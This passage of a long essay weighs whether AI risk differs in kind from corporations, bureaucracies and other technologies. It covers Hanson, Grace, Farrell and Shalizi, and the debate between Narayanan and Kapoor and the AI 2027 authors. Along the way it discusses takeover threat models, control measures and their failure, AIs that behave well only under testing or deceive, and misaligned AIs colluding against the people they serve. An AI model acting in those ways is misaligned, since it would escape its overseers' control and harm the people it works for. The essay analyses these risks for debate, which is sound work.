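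Hanson hopes that robots will keep the peace with us through the same law they use among themselves. They would then have a reason to leave our savings alone, since robbing us would weaken rules they rely on too. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he answers the philosopher David Chalmers, who had described AI systems with provably benign values as an ideal. Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties.

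But a legal system can protect insiders' property without protecting outsiders'. In 1832 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Six years later soldiers drove the Cherokee off that land, while American property law continued to work well for the settlers.

The legal scholar Peter Salib proposes a newer version of the remedy in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). He thinks treating very capable AI systems purely as property makes a catastrophe more likely, and that a small set of private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts, might make it less likely. An AI system with such rights would have something to lose by breaking the law, but it could also use those rights to gain wealth and influence.

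Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote an early reply to Hanson, *Everyone else prefers laws to values*. She agrees that laws will matter more than values in most cases, because outsiders can check compliance with a rule more easily than they can check values. For example, it is hard to find out whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and practically impossible to find out whether its decisions about them are the best ones by some agreed set of values. She counts organisations as intelligences greater than human ones, and we already restrain them with laws. But she thinks the first advanced AI's values might matter most if it were so powerful that only its programmer had any say.

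### Would one system outrun the rest?

Hanson doubts that any system will get so far ahead. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), he writes that advances rarely come in one big lump, that few technologies improve abilities broadly, and that a single project can seldom keep a powerful technology secret for long. The feared takeover would need exceptions to all three patterns. A reader replied that the first two exceptions would occur together, because a system able to improve itself would also progress suddenly.

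The reply considerably changes the odds. Suppose, using invented figures, that one advance in ten is lumpy, one in ten is broad and one in ten stays secret. If these features are independent, one advance in 1,000 has all three. If every broad advance is also lumpy, and secrecy is still independent, one in 100 does.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says it is usually best to wait until a problem appears in substantial form before working on it. He allows that there could be exceptions, and says the case for starting early on AI rests mostly on arguments that it is one, but he thinks the evidence for that is weak.

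If no single system gets ahead, there may be many competing ones. *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines Hanson's position, and a commenter on the essay defended that position with an analogy. Smart people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and do not think of themselves as one group. AIs might also quarrel with one another, with humans on both sides. This is a good reason to doubt scenarios in which all AI systems act as one. But rivals can also cooperate at someone else's expense. The European powers competed all over the world, yet in 1884 and 1885 they met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming African territory, without the participation of any African ruler.

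### Speed, upbringing and bargaining power

Speed is a difference of degree, but it can still matter, as Yampolskiy's comparison of a sudden jump in temperature with gradual global warming suggests. Parents usually have a couple of decades to teach their children and arrange for their own old age. If AI systems overtook people within a year or two, people would have little time for either. Hanson already accepts that AI speeds things up, so advocates who rely on speed need evidence that AI will overtake people that quickly.

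Carlsmith points out that the people most worried about AI generally care about where its values would come from, not that its minds would be made of silicon. Hanson expects AIs to think and act roughly like humans, because developers will design them for jobs that humans do now. Carlsmith thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AIs that fit into the economy would share human values. A con man, for example, can fit into an office without sharing his colleagues' values.

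Human upbringing seems to limit how far values can drift. Anthropologists have found that cultures vary enormously but also have much in common, including care for children and mourning for the dead. But human upbringing doesn't guarantee kindness. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the killers shared a language, and often a church, with their victims.

AI systems learn from a vast amount of human writing and may absorb human values along with it. Grace (2022) compares values to faces in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk). Image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose, as a child drawing a face from memory might. A system that learned our values as well as these generators have learned faces might come very close to them. She also mentions that a system might only pretend to have the values its developers want, in which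 case the comparison fails. AI systems may well acquire values in a way that differs in kind from a human upbringing, but the danger depends on how far their values end up from ours, which is again a matter of degree.

Carlsmith also draws the opposite conclusion from Hanson's argument. He says that if future humans' values would drift until they made a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection, we have a reason to exert more control over the future, not to relax about AI. He is rightly uncomfortable with this conclusion, since few of us would want the ancient Greeks to have fixed our values.

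He replies that we should ask whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they had not. If the case against slavery could have persuaded Aristotle, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. An advocate can therefore accept changes brought about by argument and still fear others. Hanson cannot easily use this reply, since he denies that reason had much to do with past changes in values. The distinction does not automatically single out AI either, since an AI might argue us out of our errors and human descendants might forget what we cared about.

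The last difference is whether people would keep any bargaining power once AIs had displaced them. Hanson expects wages to fall below what a human needs to live on when AIs can replace almost all human labour, and he advises people to insure against this. Workers would then have little leverage. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argues that liberal democracy arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. A state whose machines did the work and the fighting would no longer have that reason to treat its citizens well. People would still own property, but Carlsmith doubts that property laws would restrain AIs that held most of the hard power.

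Retired people also do little paid work and no fighting, yet in many countries they live comfortably. They have votes, savings and children who love them. They also benefit because the young expect to grow old. A thirty-year-old who votes to confiscate pensions sets a precedent for his own retirement, but an AI system will never become an elderly human. This difference comes closest to being one of kind rather than degree. Hanson could answer that an AI might expect newer AIs to surpass it, and might therefore want a law that protects the obsolete. Such a law would help us only if it treated obsolete people and obsolete machines alike.

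Another reader of Hanson's 2023 post noticed that his list leaves out a difference, which is that everybody dies in the feared AI takeover. When one human generation replaces another, the old die of old age and humanity continues. Hanson may regard AIs as humanity's continuation, but that would be no comfort to anyone they killed. He warns against being too sure that fast-changing human descendants would never kill their elders, but it is reasonable to think they are less likely to do so than machines whose values nobody can yet verify.

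### Would the same argument condemn corporations?

In a 2022 essay, Grace objects that the usual case for existential risk from AI is too broad because it also applies to corporations, which already exist. She sets out the case in three steps: superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be about as bad as extinction, and together such systems could take control from humans. Corporations cause real problems, she says, but we do not generally expect them to end humanity, so the argument proves too much.

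The table breaks her steps into smaller premises and marks how well each one carries over.

| Premise about corporations | Where the parallel holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| They pursue goals | Firms plan for profit, and the market punishes those that ignore it | Managers and departments often work against each other |
| Their goals do harm if taken to an extreme | Pollution and fraud can pay | A firm needs living customers |
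| It is hard to give them the right goals | A mission statement settles very little | Owners can replace managers, and courts can demand documents |
| Most goals give them reason to seek power | Firms lobby, merge and try to dominate markets | Conquest usually costs far more than trade |
| They are more capable than individuals | Nobody could build an airliner alone | Their plans depend on what their staff can think of |
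| They could take control from humanity | The East India Company ruled much of India | Governments are stronger, and firms need people |

The parallel is strong for having goals and for having abilities beyond any individual's. It is weakest for the claims that make the original argument alarming: that achieving the goals would be as bad as extinction, and that nobody could stop the systems from achieving them.

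Grace herself suggests why corporations do not destroy the world. They consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, and they may not be smart or coherent enough. If these limits are the reason, she says, the argument about AI has to mention them and show that AI lacks them.

A company's human staff do restrain it, but slowly. In 1996 Jeffrey Wigand, a former research executive at the tobacco firm Brown & Williamson, went on television and accused the firm of manipulating nicotine. By then cigarette makers had been misleading the public about the dangers of smoking for about four decades. The East India Company found enough willing recruits to have an army of some 200,000 men in the early nineteenth century. The effective restraint on it was a more powerful organisation, the British government, which took over its rule in India in 1858.

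The claim that corporations are not smart enough is less certain. Grace argues that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation, and much less from individual brains. A Stone Age genius might have struggled all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from overseas. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's great mathematicians. On this view, an AI only somewhat smarter than a person would achieve far less than a large company already does. But Grace also guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, so a large group of them could have the advantages of a company without needing meetings to coordinate.

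Grace uses "coherence" to mean how consistently a system pursues a goal. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees in a very limited way. A more coherent system would insulate the house, lobby for cheaper fuel and end up running a mining empire to maintain that temperature. Companies fall in between. She thinks the market may favour AI systems that also stop well short of the extreme, because customers want predictable help. Such a system might try to make Walmart profitable without trying to rewire anyone's brain to do it. If AI systems turn out like that, the parallel with corporations holds and this part of the case for treating AI as an exception fails.

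Grace's essay also suggests a reason the pursuit of power has limits. She would like some good romance, and control of the universe would no doubt help, but getting it would be so difficult that she never considers it. Companies similarly seek power where it is easy to get, for instance by lobbying, and otherwise they trade. For Hanson's robots to obey the law, trade would also have to be more profitable for them than robbery. Instrumental convergence, which advocates use to explain why an AI would seek power, therefore implies only that power is useful. Whether an AI would try to seize control depends on how difficult that would be and what the AI could lose by trying.

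*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the EA Forum, objects that she chose the wrong organisations, because the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company and the largest risks should come from the most powerful organisations. A parallel with governments is less reassuring than one with companies, since governments have fought world wars and built nuclear arsenals. Most people who welcome technology accept governments anyway, but on the condition that courts, elections and a free press restrain them.

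Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, contend that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different argument avoids them. Revising an argument after someone finds a counterexample isn't special pleading if the revision explains why the counterexample differs. Someone who claims that things fall when you let go of them, and then sees a helium balloon rise, can reasonably add "if they are heavier than the air they displace", because this condition explains why a stone falls and the balloon doesn't. Advocates of the AI risk argument can likewise add a condition that excludes corporations if it explains why corporations are less dangerous.

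### Markets and bureaucracies

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi extend the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), Farrell discusses the shoggoth, which some engineers have used as an image for language models. Shoggoths are shapeless servants in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebelled against their masters. Farrell and Shalizi reply that we have lived among shoggoths for centuries, because markets and bureaucracies are vast, process more information than any person could, draw in more and more of the world and cannot care about the people they harm. Farrell also quotes a 2010 essay in which Shalizi argued that the Singularity, the moment when runaway technology transforms human life beyond recognition, has already happened and was the Industrial Revolution.

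Shalizi says that such systems have a "drive" to expand but avoids the word "purpose", which he finds too human. He and Farrell are equally unwilling to attribute purposes to AI. Their paper with two others, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), describes large models as a means of using information that other people have accumulated. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) calls it a category error to think of the models as self-motivated agents in the making. Their comparison thus combines two objections. The criterion of being a vast, inhuman system is too broad because older systems also meet it, and the criterion of having goals of its own does not fit AI.

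Farrell and Shalizi explain that AI resembles these older systems because all of them simplify. They use the term "coarse-graining" for a summary that keeps some features of a complicated thing and discards the rest. Prices and census categories are examples. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so buyers no longer had to inspect every load. Owners of grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher grade, and farmers felt cheated by a system they could hardly explain. A language model is a coarse-graining of the text it learned from. Because developers train it to do well on average, it will do worse in rare situations, sometimes without any sign that something is wrong.

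Other members of this class can be dangerous. Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests, so the central authorities took too much grain and over 30 million people starved. Officials had goals, but the disaster did not require the bureaucracy to have goals of its own. AI without goals could therefore still do great harm, but advocates would have one less reason to treat it differently from a bureaucracy.

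Something can also be both a social technology and an agent. A corporation is a set of relationships among people, but it also makes plans, hires lawyers and buys its competitors. A language model may only summarise human writing, but developers can connect it to tools and run it repeatedly until it completes a task. The description "social technology" helps explain how AI will change offices and governments, but it does not settle whether some AI systems will pursue goals. Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge that they are not testing their account against the one they reject.

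### What agency and power leave out

A criterion based only on agency and power also covers companies. But companies need workers and customers, and they face governments that are stronger than they are. An improved criterion would exclude companies by requiring that a system pursue its own goals, be able to continue without human cooperation, and be more capable than the institutions that might restrain it. Those institutions would have AI too, so, as Grace points out, the fair comparison is between an independent AI system and people with the best available tools, not people on their own.

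This criterion excludes Walmart, which could not operate if its workers and customers stayed home. It also excludes the Chinese government, which needs soldiers and officials, and markets, which are made up of buyers and sellers. The criterion meets the condition of relevance too, because people who can refuse to cooperate have a way to stop something they fear. A company that ran entirely on AI and needed no human workers or customers could satisfy the criterion, and a consistent advocate should then worry about it as much as about any other AI system.

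The descendants Hanson describes are harder to exclude. The young can already manage without the cooperation of the very old, and they are usually stronger. They protect the old because they care about them and expect to be old one day. To answer Hanson as well as Grace, the criterion must also require that the system have no comparable reason to protect the people it displaces.

Each addition makes the criterion harder for AI to meet. Today's AI systems depend on people to make their chips and maintain the buildings that house them, so the requirement of independence from human cooperation fits existing systems less well than the ones advocates predict.

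## Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in an April 2025 essay that AI is a normal technology. AI's dependence on people is central to their case, and they think outside limits of this kind will matter more than anything that happens inside the systems. In September 2025 they published a guide for readers who had misunderstood the essay.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that calling AI normal means people should treat it as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that technologies divide into normal and abnormal ones. Electricity and the internet are normal in their sense. They expect AI to transform mental work much as earlier machines transformed physical work, but they object to treating it as something like a separate species.

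"AI as Normal Technology" uses its title phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Someone in 1900 could have correctly described the car as a luxury for the rich, wrongly predicted that it would remain one, and still given good advice about brakes. Similarly, people's use of chatbots mostly for writing and looking things up supports the description of current AI but is weak evidence for the prediction.

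Narayanan and Kapoor start from the view that AI is similar enough to past technologies that well-established patterns should hold for it too, unless there is specific evidence to the contrary. Anyone who argues that AI is an exception therefore has the burden of proof, but can meet it by showing a relevant difference between AI and those technologies.

### The slow road from invention to use

They rely most on the pattern of delay between a technology's invention and its effects, which they divide into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, often with changes to organisations, habits and laws. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, a new language model is an invention,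 a research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when law firms take up the tool in large numbers. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the four stages with language models, an AI code editor, individuals who make simple apps with it, and extreme personalisation.

Electrification shows how long the last stage can take. The economic historian Paul David found that productivity gains were hard to see for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand where the belts could reach. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left everything else alone, which saved them little. The large gains came after owners gave machines their own motors, rearranged the floor around the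 flow of work, and changed how they hired and trained people.

Where mistakes can cause serious harm, the need for safety further slows AI's development and use. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. The tool relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so its predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. A game-playing program such as AlphaZero can learn chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars went through a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took more than two decades because letting cars learn by crashing would be dangerous.

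Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distrust statistics on how many people have tried AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

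The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. The group had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent, in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, although the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking permission. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

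In response, the guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. This is so far from the other figure for doctors that the two surveys must have asked different people or meant different things by "use". Hours of use are also an imperfect measure. Alexander and his colleagues mention suspicions, which the American government denied, that officials took the formula for the 2025 tariffs from a chatbot. If they did, a few minutes of use affected world trade but barely registered in the statistics on working hours.

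The argument that AI will diffuse slowly is weakest when applied to AI companies' own use of it. A company can let its researchers use a new model the day it is built, without approval from a procurement committee or regulator. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive use of AI to be AI research inside these companies, and expects the other most important adopters to be governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design doesn't remove the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

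By 2026, software engineering was the obvious place to look for evidence. In an interview published by Persuasion, Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that AI was already writing most of the code and that the number of software engineers was still growing, if perhaps more slowly than before. He divides their work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did all the writing instantly, about two-thirds of the work would remain, so an engineer could finish projects only about one and a half times as fast. Mounk asked what would stop AI from taking over the other two parts within three, five or ten years. Narayanan's answer relies heavily on the need for a human to be accountable, but societies and firms choose to require this and could choose otherwise.

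### When slowness is no protection

Slow diffusion is a good reply to the claim that AI advances faster than institutions can adapt, but it is less relevant to the other criteria. The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of inferring from gradual effects that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, and objects that a slow transformation can still be different in kind. Agriculture took thousands of years to spread and changed human life more than the telephone did. Narayanan and Kapoor also make separate arguments about control, so their case does not rest entirely on speed.

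The obstacles to diffusion also slow helpful uses more than harmful ones. A program that succeeds once in a hundred attempts is useless to a payroll department, but a fraudster who sends 10,000 messages with it will catch 100 people and lose little from the other 9,900. Safety rules, trials and staff training delay the payroll department, while an attacker skips them. A system can therefore be dangerous well before it is reliable enough for an employer to want it.

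Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, accepting that determined adversaries can train their own AI tools and that offensive capabilities might increase suddenly. They reply that defenders can use AI too. A software company can find and fix flaws in its own code before anyone exploits them, and email filters can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. This is a sensible answer, but it depends on how quickly defenders adopt AI. If hospitals and water companies adopt it as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor predict, they will also be slow to use it for defence.

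### Power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather not talk about "intelligence". Like Pinker, they deny that it is a single quantity, and they think the word has no clear meaning in comparisons between species. They think the important thing is power, the ability to change one's environment. Like Grace, they credit human power mostly to shared knowledge, and also to tools, rather than to better brains.

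Narayanan and Kapoor then describe the feared catastrophe in two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and growing power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capability is likely to increase indefinitely, so prevention has to happen at one of these steps. In their account, advocates of alignment doubt that anyone could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining dangerous power, so they focus on ensuring that a powerful system would not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the first step, keeping capable systems from gaining that much power.

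They think this is feasible because an AI system's power depends partly on the environment in which people deploy it, and people control that environment. "Power is not just a property of the AI system itself," Narayanan told a New York Times podcast, in a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025). However capable a model is at banking, it can't move money until somebody gives it access to an account.

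A system that was good enough at breaking into computers could take access that nobody had given it, and one that was good enough at deceiving people could persuade them to give it more. Such capabilities are themselves ways of gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy can still work against them, but only if the safeguards are strong enough to withstand the system's hacking and deception.

That depends on their further claim that AI will not be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. They predict that it will not clearly beat well-equipped human teams at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that chess is an exception, since a grandmaster working with a chess program can do little better than play its moves. But they think few important tasks depend on rapid calculation as much as chess does.

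Alexander and his colleagues see no reason for AI to stop near the human level. In the AI Futures Project reply, they compare expecting it to stop there to concluding that nothing can move faster than 25 miles an hour because the fastest human runs at that speed. They also recommend a satirical paper by Ben Garfinkel and others, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. It may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, because size has several dimensions and no obvious way to weigh them against each other, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Likewise, it may be unclear whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but he was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

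The satire works against the complaint that "intelligence" is undefined. It is weaker against the argument about power, because Narayanan and Kapoor never said that the abilities of people and machines had reached a ceiling. In their guide, they object that Alexander treats human ability as a biological limit, whereas they argue that better tools, including AI, keep raising it.

But their comparison between AI and people with AI also has a weakness. If most important work does come to resemble chess, the best human team would be one that did whatever its AI advised, and it could match other AI systems only as long as its own AI was loyal. Alignment would then matter even for someone who had set out to do without it. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that if an attacker's AI and a defender's AI are both misaligned, they might make a deal with each other and ignore the people they work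 for.

### Control without full trust

Narayanan and Kapoor see a very limited role for two common ideas of how to control AI. In one, developers align the system so well that they can leave safety decisions to it. In the other, a person approves every action. A clerk who must approve 2,000 decisions a day will soon approve them without reading them, and a company that insists on careful approval may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

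They find many methods between the two, most of which engineers already use for other machines. Auditors can test a system before deployment and periodically afterwards. Monitoring programs can raise an alarm when its behaviour changes, and circuit breakers can halt it, as they have halted stock trading since the "flash crash" of 2010, to which automated trading seemed to contribute. A fail-safe returns a faulty system to a harmless state. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, limits each program to the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, or use simple, reliable AI systems to supervise more capable ones.

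An AI agent that pays a company's invoices could have its own account holding only one week's money, with no access to the rest. A separate program could compare each payment with a purchase order and hold any that don't match, and large payments could be delayed a day so that somebody could cancel them. An employee would then review perhaps 20 doubtful payments instead of 2,000 ordinary ones. These measures don't depend on the agent having good values, and they would work as well against a dishonest clerk.

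Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to want such controls because uncontrolled systems make expensive mistakes. Their best evidence is from driverless cars. Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, moved ahead, while Uber sold its driverless unit and General Motors gave up on Cruise. They acknowledge that social media companies arguably neglected safety for years and still did well, since it is much harder to trace a teenager's unhappiness to an algorithm than a crash to a car.

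Narayanan and Kapoor, like Pinker, expect ordinary testing to catch machines that take orders too literally. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips ran red lights and robbed the shop, they argue, its makers would redesign it long before anyone let it manage a factory. Alexander and his colleagues reply with the example of Grok, the website X's chatbot. In July 2025 X released an update that instructed Grok to avoid political correctness, and Grok began to call itself "MechaHitler". X took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The public embarrassment led to a correction, so the episode also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but the testing happened after release and on the public.

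Tests are less informative about a system that behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Pinker's faith in engineers had the same problem, but Narayanan and Kapoor take this possibility more seriously than he did. They report that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, and they call deception an engineering problem, though an important one. They argue that defenders have the advantage because they can examine the system's internals, use other AI to look for signs of deception, and keep further protections in place in case deception goes undetected.

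Their opponents accept these measures as a way to buy time. The AI Futures Project thinks controls will work while AI is near the human level and fail as it moves beyond that. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides everyone's enemies into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and not-Mossad. A good password is enough to stop the second group, but nothing will stop Mossad. Intelligence agencies do face such enemies, and even with excellent computer security they still worry about whether their own staff are loyal. The comparison holds only if AI becomes as far beyond its overseers as Mossad is beyond an ordinary email user, and the two sides disagree about whether that will happen.

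### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if we do not know whether it is actually zero but could find out through further observation or research.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the risk of misalignment as a kind of uncertainty that research can resolve, because the argument for it depends on assumptions about how AI systems work, and research can show whether those assumptions hold. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on its course, so barring intervention the outcome was fixed, and the 2% reflected imprecise measurements. More observations settled the question. A 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different. That outcome depends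 on decisions and accidents that haven't happened yet, so more research will not bring the estimate to zero.

Alexander and his colleagues call the distinction incoherent. In the AI Futures Project reply, they write that someone with complete foreknowledge would also put the chance of nuclear war at 0% or 100%, while ordinary forecasters disagree widely about it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. They also point out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, even though nobody has a precise model of that either.

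They are right that the two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together, but it is still useful to know which part of a risk research could remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that advanced AI systems could turn on people, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they could. The overall risk is then 2%. Research that established whether they could would change it to either zero or 20%, and either answer would be worth a great deal of money.

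But until somebody does that research, the risk is 2%, and calling it speculative doesn't make it smaller than any other 2% risk. Astronomers treated the asteroid YR4 as a reason to point more telescopes at the sky, and they could wait for better data because they knew the date of the possible impact. Nobody has such a date for AI, and waiting would be a bad plan if the decisive evidence were the catastrophe itself.

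Alexander and his colleagues suspect that Narayanan and Kapoor want to neglect speculative risks. They use the early weeks of COVID, as Aaronson did against Pinker, to show how badly that can turn out. The charge is only partly fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty and to prefer measures that help whichever side is right, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They do conclude that inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press deserve more attention than misalignment, but only if AI is normal.

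### How much can "normal" stretch?

Narayanan and Kapoor openly leave military AI out of their essay because it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. This excludes the users who perhaps have the strongest reason to give machines power quickly. The AI Futures Project objects that armed forces are central to any arms race, and notes that the US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which never set off an arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons. By that analogy, calling AI normal is a little like calling nuclear technology normal after setting aside nuclear weapons, which governments have treated as an exception since 1945.

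In the Persuasion interview, Mounk remarked that a change on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal. Narayanan answered mainly by talking about time. Retraining and ordinary lawmaking would be useless if everything changed within a year or two, but they can work over decades. Mounk said he agreed about the speed of the change but wasn't yet sure about its eventual scale. On scale, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress, over a few decades, to systems that could replace people in much of what they do. If that is his view, the post says, "normal" is the wrong word.

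In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a very weak claim, almost a tautology to many readers. They mainly argue that a long chain of causes runs from AI's capabilities to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Hardly anyone would deny this. But they also say in the guide that control without alignment is possible and doesn't even seem particularly hard, which is a strong claim that many AI researchers reject. The weak claim doesn't support the strong one. A long chain of causes also runs from a virus in a market to a pandemic, and people can intervene at many points along it, but they may fail at all of them.

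Audrey Watters (2026), a critic of educational technology, asked in a November talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, what had changed since Narayanan and Kapoor published their book *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. She doubted that AI had begun to work as advertised and wondered whether people had grown used to the deception. To her, "normal" implies a story in which technology always moves forward and people must adapt. She drew on the historian David Noble, who studied industrial automation in postwar America and argued that engineers served the interests of owners and government agencies while presenting their work as neutral progress.

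Some of this criticism is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, as Watters half admits when she calls her own reading ungenerous. They explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own course, and they say that AI companies have harmed journalism and the arts. Watters has no sympathy for warnings of extinction either, and says that those who make them exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she sees, as the other critics do not, that whether "treat it like other technologies" is reassuring advice depends on whether you think electrification and the internet went well on the whole. She doesn't, so to her it sounds like advice to repeat a mistake.

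### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then drafted a joint statement. The resulting paper, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists 11 points on which Kapoor and Narayanan agree with three of *AI 2027*'s authors.

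The first two points of agreement matter most to whether AI is an exception. Both camps agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning systems that can learn, adapt, work on their own and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything humans do faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if such systems are developed and deployed within the next decade, things will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

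This concedes a lot to the advocates, because it grants that a property of AI could justify an exception. The remaining dispute is whether AI will have that property, and when. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI to come from making language models larger in a laboratory. They think it would take long practice in the real world, which limits the pace, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates. If strong AGI arrived over many decades, Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework might still be useful until then, but they decline to say what would come afterwards.

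It will be hard to tell whether Narayanan and Kapoor or their opponents are right. Both camps thought AI systems might outscore human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029, so neither result would refute either camp.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems must not have autonomous control of critical infrastructure, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They disagree about whether controls will keep working. *AI 2027* predicts that controls will fail as AI becomes superhuman, which would make alignment essential.

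The last point of agreement is hard to reconcile with the original thesis. All five authors say that rapid, secret improvement of AI inside a company would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor had written in their guide that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They could reply that a company that uses a model for its own research has already deployed it. But then deployment can begin in secret on the day a model is finished, and the decades of slow diffusion that reassure them about hospitals and law firms offer no protection in this case.

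## Which criteria do the systems of 2025 and 2026 meet?

Whether AI meets the advocates' criteria depends partly on what current systems can do. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made testable predictions about two tasks that feature prominently in hopes and fears about AI. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

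They reason that people are already close to the best possible performance at these tasks. Chance decides part of what happens, and no amount of skill removes the resulting error, which they call irreducible. Suppose a candidate really has a 70% chance of winning an election. A common way to score a forecast is to count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, then square the difference between the stated probability and the result. Lower scores are better. Over many such elections, a perfect forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and a good one who says 60% will average 0.22. If trained people already score 0.22, no machine can beat them by more than 0.01.

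Narayanan and Kapoor did not define "meaningfully" and said it was unclear how much to allow for small human weaknesses, such as impatience in an argument. They also set a demanding standard for AI, because the trained humans they compare it with may work in teams and use simple automated tools.

### Forecasting world events

Metaculus (2026), a platform where people compete to predict public events, announced in February that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI. It projected that AI could pass the platform's wider community by April and the professionals by mid-2027.

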